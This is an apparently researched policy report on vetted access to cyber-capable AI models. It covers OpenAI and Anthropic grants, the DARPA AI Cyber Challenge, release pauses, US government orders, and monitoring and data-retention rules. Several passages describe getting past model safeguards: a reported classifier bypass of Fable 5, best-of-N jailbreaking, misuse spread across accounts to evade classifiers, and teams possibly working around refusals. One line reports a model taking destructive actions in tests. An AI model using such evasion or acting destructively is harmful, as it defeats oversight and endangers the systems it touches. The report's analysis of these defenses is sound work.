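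Most of the early recipients named in OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) were university researchers. A lab at UC Berkeley worked on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A group at Boston University tried to make models better at finding and fixing flaws in code, and another at UC Santa Cruz studied agents that respond on their own to network intruders. The grants did not pay for anyone to defend a hospital, for example, though hospitals might eventually benefit from the research.

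The $10 million that OpenAI added in February 2026 was for teams that had already found and fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software or critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first four recipients but not the size of their grants. Two of the four, Socket and Semgrep, work on the security of the third-party code that companies build into their software. The other two, Calif and Trail of Bits, combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers.

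At least two of the four recipients got looser safeguards or early models as well as money. Socket said its grant came alongside access to more permissive models through Trusted Access for Cyber, and that both programs select defenders with a proven record. Semgrep (2026) reported receiving a grant and early access to models with stronger cyber abilities.

The grants exclude some work that the access program allows. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* rules out offensive-security projects and asks applicants to share their results for the public's benefit. A penetration-testing firm could get OpenAI's approval to develop exploits and still be ineligible for a grant for that work.

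OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint effort with Trail of Bits, begun in June 2026, to help open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits engineers search for flaws with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive model. The maintainers see the model's output but do not use the model themselves. They get free ChatGPT Pro, credits for their own development work and conditional access to Codex Security.

OpenAI reported hundreds of security issues and dozens of accepted patches from the first 19 projects. Trail of Bits engineers checked every issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produced many false alarms. According to the October update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif later used the general model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently.

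### Anthropic's credits and donations

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing's members and other participants in the Mythos Preview trial. An equal split of the full amount among the program's roughly 200 members would have given each $500,000, enough for about 1,300 of the $375 scans in the earlier example. Because the model was restricted, the credits paid for work that members could not have bought from Anthropic outside the trial.

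After the June price cut, each remaining dollar of credit bought two and a half times as many tokens. At Mythos 5.2's price of $120 per scan, $35 million would pay for about 290,000 scans, slightly more than $100 million would have bought in April. But recipients of the smaller fund would need access to Mythos 5.2 to run that many scans.

That smaller fund is the Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic created for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The grants have three purposes:

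- patching known vulnerabilities in widely used projects;
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy;
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

Anthropic decided to start with a few large pilot grants and find out what worked. In August it named no recipients but promised details within weeks. Because the money goes to organizations, a volunteer who maintains a library alone would probably benefit only through one of those organizations.

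Usage credits cannot pay people to check findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities from its scans of important software and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. More free scanning would add to the backlog of unreviewed findings. As part of Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. This is much less than the credits, but the organizations can spend it on staff.

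Anthropic and OpenAI also joined AWS, Google and Microsoft in providing $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation project that had handled the offer of Mythos to curl. AWS contributed $2.5 million of that. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, a security director at AWS said projects needed tools and expertise as well as funding to cope with AI-generated reports.

Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the full fund would cover 150 awards of that size. SC Media lists Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code among the products governments can use. A city that wanted fewer blocked requests on Opus 4.8 would presumably still have to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

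### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The most detailed public record of how security teams use subsidized models comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended before either company had a verified-access program. The contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and aimed to develop systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the systems into use, according to the agency's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

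A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reports that each finalist received $2 million to keep working.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the teams' code, the organizers' database and discussions with the teams. Their group includes Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, so they had unusually good information but also some stake in how the contest looks.

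#### How the final worked

The organizers prepared 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, including curl and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. They planted 63 flaws, most written by hand and modeled on old vulnerabilities so that the AI models could not rely on memorized answers. Some challenges required a system to search a whole codebase, while others required it to examine a recent change, as a maintainer would before accepting new code.

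The teams could not intervene in their systems for about 143 hours. Each system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, usually by crashing the program, and up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. These values fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Systems could also earn points for judging whether warnings from other tools were correct and for linking each flaw to its patch.

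The organizers multiplied each challenge's score by an accuracy factor:

$$A = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

Here *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only about 6%. The organizers wanted to leave room for experiments, but a volunteer maintainer would be much less forgiving if half the reports were wrong.

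Even this mild penalty affected the prizes. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. It received $1.5 million instead of the $3 million for second place.

#### What the systems found

Together, the seven finalists did much better than the semifinalists had a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

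| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 43 of 63 (68%) |

The Record and others reported at the time that the finalists had found 77% of the planted flaws. That figure and the 61% patch rate were based on DARPA's initial count of 70 planted flaws, which it later corrected to 63. The 68% patch rate is a share of all planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. The teams patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

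The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Every team found at least one.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Much of the lead came about because Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end of the final, while the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through.

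#### Combining models with conventional tools

All seven systems used fuzzing, a technique that predates today's AI models. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast and requires no understanding of the code, but it is poor at finding flaws that only a very specific input will reach.

A language model can read the code and work out what that input should look like. Suppose a program unpacks a compressed file, checks that the contents follow a certain pattern, and only then reaches the faulty line. A fuzzer could alter files at random for days without passing the check, but a model can write a short script that builds a file with the right pattern and compresses it correctly.

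Five teams had models search for flaws directly as well as help the fuzzer. Most of these teams passed results both ways between the models and the fuzzer. If a model's input nearly worked, the fuzzer tried variations on it, and if the fuzzer got near suspicious code, a model tried to trigger a flaw there. The other two teams used models in their searches mainly to give the fuzzer better starting material.

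To find out how much this added, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws after the contest. It found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to the language models. The comparison favored the fuzzer, because the researchers pointed it at the parts of each program that led to a flaw, while the contestants had to search for them.

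Kim drew a similar lesson from winning, telling The Record that AI had raised the bar but that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go."

The systems relied much more on models for patching. A typical system worked out the cause of a crash, wrote a fix, rebuilt the program and ran the crashing input again. If the program still crashed, the model tried again. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents because it expected each to succeed in different cases. Trail of Bits split the job into small steps and used mid-priced models.

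Passing the tests did not guarantee a good patch. For each of the 63 flaws, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered the flaw. Claude Code correctly fixed 33. For another 20, its patches passed every automated check, but human reviewers found them wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

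Claude Code and a second agent used about $340 of model time in this experiment. Checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. Free credits would have saved a defender the $340.

#### The credits and the cost per task

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, for a total of $1.05 million. They also provided smaller amounts for the semifinal.

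According to DARPA, each team should have had $150,000 in credits from the three companies. Zhang and colleagues report that each team had a budget of $50,000 for models and $85,000 for cloud computing in the scored final. The two accounts are consistent if the donations also paid for development and the three practice rounds before the final, though neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues say so explicitly.

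Five of the seven finalists spent less than a quarter of their $50,000 model budgets, and even Team Atlanta spent only 59%. In total, the finalists spent about $79,000 on models and $277,000 on cloud computing. Running fuzzers and rebuilding large programs cost far more than using models, so more model credits would not have changed much.

DARPA's widely repeated cost of about $152 per task is hard to reconcile with these totals. Dividing the roughly $355,000 by seven teams and 53 challenges, including five that the organizers did not score, gives about $960 for each team's attempt at one challenge. DARPA does not define a task and may have counted smaller units of work. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries or the $14 million that the finalists received after the semifinal.

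Dividing the total instead by the 54 planted flaws that the teams found gives about $6,600 per flaw. This overstates what one system would cost, because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. It is still a better guide than $152 to the price of a result.

#### Safeguards during the contest

Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues report that any company relaxed its safeguards for the teams. The contest is therefore evidence of what defenders can do with subsidized models, but it doesn't measure what verified access adds.

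Zhang and colleagues also don't mention refusals or rate limits among the reasons that systems failed. They describe full disks, slow builds, faulty submission software and programs that crashed in unexpected ways. Refusals may have been rare in 2025, or the teams may have worked around them. Every finalist used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and at least one system could fall back to another model when its first choice failed, so a refusal might have had very little effect on a team's results.

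The tasks were also milder than much of what verified-access programs unlock. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but turning the crash into control of a machine usually takes much more work. The contestants did not have to do that work or break into a live network. Their success suggests that defenders can do much of the work of finding and patching flaws in source code without special permission, but it is weak evidence about what penetration testers need.

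#### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so anyone, including hospitals and criminals, can download them without an identity check. But most of the systems depend on commercial models, so users still have to pay for those models and accept their developers' safeguards.

DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in all. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000, which averages $10,000 per vulnerability.

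The teams say their tools are far cheaper to run than the big AI companies' products. Trail of Bits' research director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude tokens without realizing it and find only minor bugs. Trail of Bits is not neutral about Claude's value, because it makes one of the cheaper tools and has received credits from Anthropic's main competitor.

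Operators of critical infrastructure have been hard to persuade, even at a low price. A researcher at Theori said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and some thought their own security staff were sufficient. Others wanted the help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices. It works with the US Department of Health and Human Services and has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers.

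## Vetted access as a condition for releasing a model

The finalists in DARPA's contest used models that anyone could buy, but a developer may offer one of today's strongest models only to approved users. Vetting then controls access to the model itself. OpenAI's February 2026 pilot lifted some blocks for approved defenders while the public kept the ordinary models, so the public would have lost nothing if OpenAI had cancelled it. By contrast, no outside organization would have had Mythos Preview if Anthropic had cancelled Project Glasswing in April.

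In the February pilot, vetted access was an exception to the general rules, while in Glasswing it was a condition of releasing the model. If vetted access is an exception, a hospital that fails the vetting can still use the newest model with the usual blocks. If it is a condition of release, the hospital has to use an older model, even for work unrelated to security.

### What the safety frameworks require

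Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework, a policy on which precautions to take as models become more capable. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold the model to a "large increase in capabilities". The card also states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements, as quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

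The discussion includes two readings of that line. One is that the policy failed to stop a release it should have stopped. The milder reading, which a commenter prefers, is that the model posed a specific threat that a limited release could deal with, and the policy is meant for other dangers. On either reading, Anthropic restricted the model by its own judgment and apparently could have released it to everyone without breaking its policy.

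According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, part of a set of online notes on the system card, version 3.0 of the policy also relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic assesses cyber risks among other threats. An outsider therefore can't tell from a model's test scores alone whether Anthropic will restrict it.

The *Overview* in the same notes reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking contests, and scored 0.83 on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws. The CyberGym score is only about five percentage points above that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public with its default safeguards. A gap that small is a poor reason to sell one model to everybody and withhold the other. The Firefox test provides a much better reason, because Mythos 5 built working exploits ten times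 as often as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also restricted a model that behaved better than its predecessors. In one set of tests, the model took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases, down from 25% two generations earlier. The company mainly worried about how much damage people could do with the model's hacking skills, and good behavior in most conversations doesn't resolve that concern.

OpenAI set a more explicit threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" cyber capability if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. These safeguards can include refusals, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI can therefore still release the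 model to the public if the other safeguards are good enough.

Until June 2026, OpenAI mostly used vetting as an exception, reserving only its permissive versions for approved defenders.

### Anthropic's reasoning from April to November

Anthropic meant its restriction on models as strong as Mythos Preview to be temporary. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's "eventual goal" of letting users safely deploy such models at scale, for security and many other purposes, once it had better safeguards. He considered the restriction a reasonable trade-off because the risks were credible and trusted teams would get extra time to prepare.

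By June 9, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough for a general release. It split the new model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the model's powerful capabilities. Vetting now determined only who could use the most sensitive of those capabilities.

The split made the classifiers much more important, because general release depended on how well they worked. When every user was vetted, a criminal first had to get an approved account, but after June 9 they could open an ordinary account and try to get past the classifiers.

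Anthropic repeated the split in September and again on November 9, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic believes more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

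In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases this on the broader argument that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack, for example, depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. If so, a developer that can't yet make a model safe enough for everyone should delay the release or choose who gets access.

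A harmful request that gets through does more damage with a stronger model, so classifiers that were adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next. Anthropic could have blocked more requests, including honest ones, but decided to delay its releases while it improved the classifiers.

#### Two separate delays

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows human intentions and values. Johnson's article describes the release as delayed by six weeks, but that figure is the length of the pretraining delay. The release pause is a separate decision about finished or nearly finished models,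 and Amodei gives no date for it in the passage Johnson quotes.

Neither delay affects models already on sale. Customers can still use Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so a hospital approved for Defense Access loses nothing for now.

Amodei's wording covers only general release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new model to vetted defenders. As in April, approved organizations would then be using a model that nobody else could get. But Anthropic has limited even its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthens its monitoring and controls, so approved outsiders might also have to wait.

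Amodei describes such delays as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished Anthropic for waiting. A more tangible loss is that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

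The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic sets the standard its classifiers have to meet and decides when they have met it. Amodei wants legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators working inside the companies, which would give outsiders some way to check such decisions.

### The executive order of June 2

The US government had begun to build its own system of vetted access in the spring. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. It works as follows:

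1. A developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

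The process resembles Glasswing, except that the government gets access first and helps choose the other partners. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over those partners. The order doesn't limit how long they may have a model before its public release.

Trump also directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help the regional hospital that was too small for Glasswing. But the order creates no legal rights, so a hospital that got no help could not sue to enforce it.

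*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the order allowed the government a 90-day head start, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump withdrew that draft hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

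The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. But Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal agencies can impose a similar requirement through their purchasing. A developer that wants to sell to the government might then have to accept the process even if the law doesn't require it.

### The export-control order of June 12

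Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a much less targeted restriction, the export-control order against foreign users that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

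The order did not fit the problem well. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's classifiers, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had those safeguards lifted. The order also restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with what Anthropic had checked. Under the order, a British engineer defending a Glasswing member's network lost access, while an American with no security experience could legally have kept using Fable 5.

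Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. This argument is partly convincing, because neither Anthropic nor its competitors know how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

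Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was harsher, calling the outcome the worst kind of licensing because the government acted after the release, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Anthropic's poor relationship with the administration also made it hard to know whether safety was the real reason.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1, after the public had been without it for 19 days.

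With the news of the reversal, Anthropic published several commitments to the government. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic said some of this work was already under way. Even so, the commitments cover much of the process that the June 2 order had described as voluntary.

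### Whether this amounts to licensing

On the day the government partly reversed its order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned a general launch but limited it at the government's request. Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

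The public has therefore had to wait for models in four different ways:

| Model | Who restricted it | What would allow a general release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | Better safeguards, which arrived with a successor |
| Fable 5, June 12 to July 1 | Commerce Department | An end to the export controls |
| GPT-5.6, from June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government clearance, reported on July 8 |
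| Anthropic's next frontier models | Anthropic | Better misuse classifiers |

Conner (2026) calls the government's part in this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner's earlier *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, makes the case at more length. Conner argues that no single step created a license, but that together the steps let the government decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The use of export controls against Anthropic is also an implicit threat to any other developer that declines a request.

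OpenAI's behavior fits this account. It agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and waited for the government before going further. But the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. It said cooperation was the best way to reach wider access, and a company might cooperate for that reason without any threat.

Critics at the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation have reached similar conclusions. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of approval before release, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the June 2 order.

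"Licensing" describes the effect on the two companies well, but the arrangement lacks features of an ordinary license, whose applicants can usually read the criteria, get a decision by a deadline and appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner still listed basic questions as open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A European agency that lost its chance to use Mythos in June can't tell from the published rules whether that could happen again.

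Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party's. In a more ordinary case, the government might accept only one of two competing security companies as a trusted partner, and the other could lose customers without learning why.

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These checks would make decisions easier to challenge, but they would also take time, and an agency dealing with a dangerous release might have only hours to act.

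### When a rival offers the same capability

A condition on one model prevents harm only if attackers can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten extortion gangs want a restricted model and vetting keeps out nine of them. With the model, each gang could break into ten hospitals a year. With the best model available without vetting, each could break into two. The number of break-ins the condition prevents is

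$$P = n(d_r - d_f)$$

where *n* is the number of gangs kept out, *d*<sub>r</sub> is the number of break-ins each could commit with the restricted model, and *d*<sub>f</sub> is the number with the freely available one. Here that is 9 × (10 − 2), or 72 a year.

If a rival then offers unvetted users a model that can manage nine break-ins, the condition prevents only the other nine. Once the rival's model is equally capable, the condition prevents none, but honest users such as the hospital's engineer still have to apply and wait for an answer.

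Anthropic already reasons this way about jailbreaks. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do the same work. Its severity can therefore fall when a competitor releases a model that can do that work, even if the jailbreak itself has not changed.

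The June suspension of Fable 5 partly tested the idea. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the suspension did almost nothing to stop attackers from finding them, while defenders lost a useful model for nearly three weeks. But the comparison covered only a few simple flaws, so it doesn't show that a rival such as Kimi K2.7 could replace Mythos 5 in a difficult attack.

Rivals are likely to match a model's easier abilities first, so its developer can drop the vetting requirement for those, much as Anthropic did in September with searches of source code. The developer can keep the requirement longest for work that only the very best models can do.

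The head start can also keep preventing break-ins after a rival catches up. Suppose that while only vetted defenders had the model in the example, they fixed enough flaws that a gang using even the strongest model could break into six hospitals a year instead of ten. When the rival's model arrives, the ten gangs together can break into 60 hospitals a year instead of 100. Vetting no longer stops any of them, but the repairs prevent 40 break-ins a year for as long as they hold. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, so most of this condition's benefit has to come from what defenders can fix by then.

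A government could extend the head start by requiring every developer to accept the same condition. Just Security argues that the June 2 order provides a sound basis for reviewing new models but undermines it by leaving the process voluntary. A developer that refuses to take part can still release its model to anyone. A binding rule would fix this for companies subject to US law.

Such a rule would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path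 to regulating these models. A US rule would also do little about weights that foreign companies publish abroad.

Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. If foreign customers switched to those models, American developers could no longer vet those customers or see what they were doing. Amodei hopes instead that other companies will copy Anthropic's restraint, because engineers and customers favor responsible developers. That pressure is probably strongest among companies competing for the same staff and customers. It gives developers that publish their weights for anyone to use much less reason to delay a release.

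## Usage rules, logging and loss of access

Anthropic and OpenAI attach conditions to approval, and a user who breaks them can lose access. Unlike publishers of open-weight models, both companies can see what approved accounts do and cut them off, because their models run on servers that they or their cloud partners operate.

### What approved users agree to

OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application form, includes the English-language contract for organizations that join the program. Only a customer's own staff may use the program, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". OpenAI bans "cyber abuse", which includes breaking into systems, stealing passwords and evading detection, but exempts authorized testing, malware analysis and incident response, so whether an activity is allowed depends more on permission than on technique.

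The exemption doesn't cover work that would "provide actionable assistance for abuse". This limit is loosely worded, since any working exploit could provide such assistance if it leaked. OpenAI offers a tier for developing exploits, so it presumably doesn't mean this literally, but a cautious lawyer might want written confirmation.

OpenAI's terms are narrower for government users. They allow only defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure the government has designated for protection, and they exclude offensive operations and general corporate security. A city-owned water utility that applied as a government body would therefore need to check whether its office network qualifies.

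A firm with Anthropic's separate approval for client work may use the model only on systems the client owns or operates, as Anthropic explained in October.

Usage rules can also cover what members do with their results. Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings within their own organizations. Anthropic later let them tell other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Under the original rule, a partner that found a flaw in a widely used library might have been unable to warn its other users.

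### Acts that stay blocked

Anthropic prohibits these acts in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- anything the user says is meant to do harm.

Todd reports that safeguards still block Red Team members in real time from deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems. Anthropic argued, in explaining its similar list of blocked acts for Fable 5, that such acts help attackers far more than defenders or are plainly criminal.

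The bans block some legitimate security testing. A hospital can use Defense Access to analyze ransomware, but its testers can't have Claude deploy ransomware to check whether the backups survive. Some companies pay for controlled floods of traffic to find out how much their websites can handle, but Anthropic's rules ban denial-of-service tests even when the owner has approved them.

### Security duties that continue after approval

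Members have to keep meeting the security requirements of their tier, and some lapses cut off access automatically. If a Red Team organization exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose their looser settings until it is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the limit, so 74 testers and two separate administrators would exceed it. A Red Team organization may also add only people on the team named in its application.

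From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individual members to turn on Advanced Account Security or have their employer attest that its login system resisted phishing, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI in the Post-Password Era*. OpenAI would suspend access for members who did neither.

Some members who joined earlier may have weaker protections than new ones. In October, Anthropic let existing members keep their access under their old terms, including the old security requirements. This avoids interrupting their work, but it also gives thieves good reason to target those accounts first.

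### Why monitoring needs stored data

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack made up of many ordinary-looking requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The developer can recognize this pattern only if it still has a record of the earlier failed prompts.

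Espionage and extortion campaigns can also span many sessions and accounts. Suppose someone uses one account to ask about a hospital's login page, a second to ask about its backup software and a third to ask about moving data out of a network unnoticed. A defender might ask any of these questions. They look much more suspicious if all three accounts began using the same payment card on the same day, but a monitoring system can't connect the requests if the developer has already deleted them.

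Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for 30 days so that its automated systems can search it for signs of misuse. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. After the 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data, except for any it must keep for a safety investigation or by law, according to its *Covered Models*.

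The last exception worries some customers. A company can be forced to hand over records only if it has kept them, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as adjacent concepts.

### The problem of client confidentiality

A penetration tester's prompts may contain a map of the client's network, working passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws. If the contract with the client forbids sharing these with third parties, the tester can't send them to a developer that will store them for a month, however carefully.

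Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes similar objections from regulated companies. Letting another company hold sensitive data can require them to notify every customer and rewrite contracts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read a flagged conversation even if the flag was justified.

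The hospital has this problem too if its security logs contain patients' names. Anthropic tells customers that use its services under a US health-privacy agreement to check which configurations can run these models. The engineer would have to check this before pasting in a log, even if the hospital already had approval for Defense Access.

Anthropic has changed its position on zero data retention several times:

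| Date in 2026 | Position of organizations with zero retention |
|---|---|
| April | Not eligible for the Cyber Verification Program |
| July | Could join through a separate workspace with retention turned on |
| October | Could join without retention if they had an exemption for Fable or Mythos |
| Early December | The same exemption, for internal use |

Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, contained the April rule. In July, Anthropic offered the separate workspace, which let a company keep zero retention for its other work but did not help if its security work was the confidential part.

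#### Whether the zero-retention option has arrived

Anthropic promised a permanent solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for checking records that stay in the customer's infrastructure. It announced the system in September and aimed to make it broadly available in the fall. In early December, Anthropic still described general availability as upcoming, so eligible customers have only the temporary exemption.

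The customer can hold the encryption keys to the stored conversations. Anthropic's software searches the conversations for patterns such as attempts to develop attacks or signs of stolen credentials, and sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider charges for storage.

The system should work well against an outsider who has stolen an account, because the customer wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. It is much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the access, because a fake security company that got through vetting would receive the warnings about its own behavior. Real-time classifiers would still run, but fewer of them apply to approved users.

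On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, only organizations with the temporary exemption from retention can use the Cyber Verification Program. Bedrock doesn't support the human review of flags that the program normally requires, so other customers can't use the program there even if they are willing to accept more monitoring.

The exemption may not help consultants, because Anthropic limits it to internal use. Companies that build defensive products for customers on Claude must accept retention. A testing firm that promised its clients confidentiality would need their consent or a special agreement with Anthropic. If a client refused, the firm would have to test that client's systems without Claude.

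OpenAI doesn't give program members zero retention by default either. According to ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?*, it is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for harmful patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. This could solve much the same problem as Anthropic's system, but the value of both depends on who acts on a warning.

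### How members lose access

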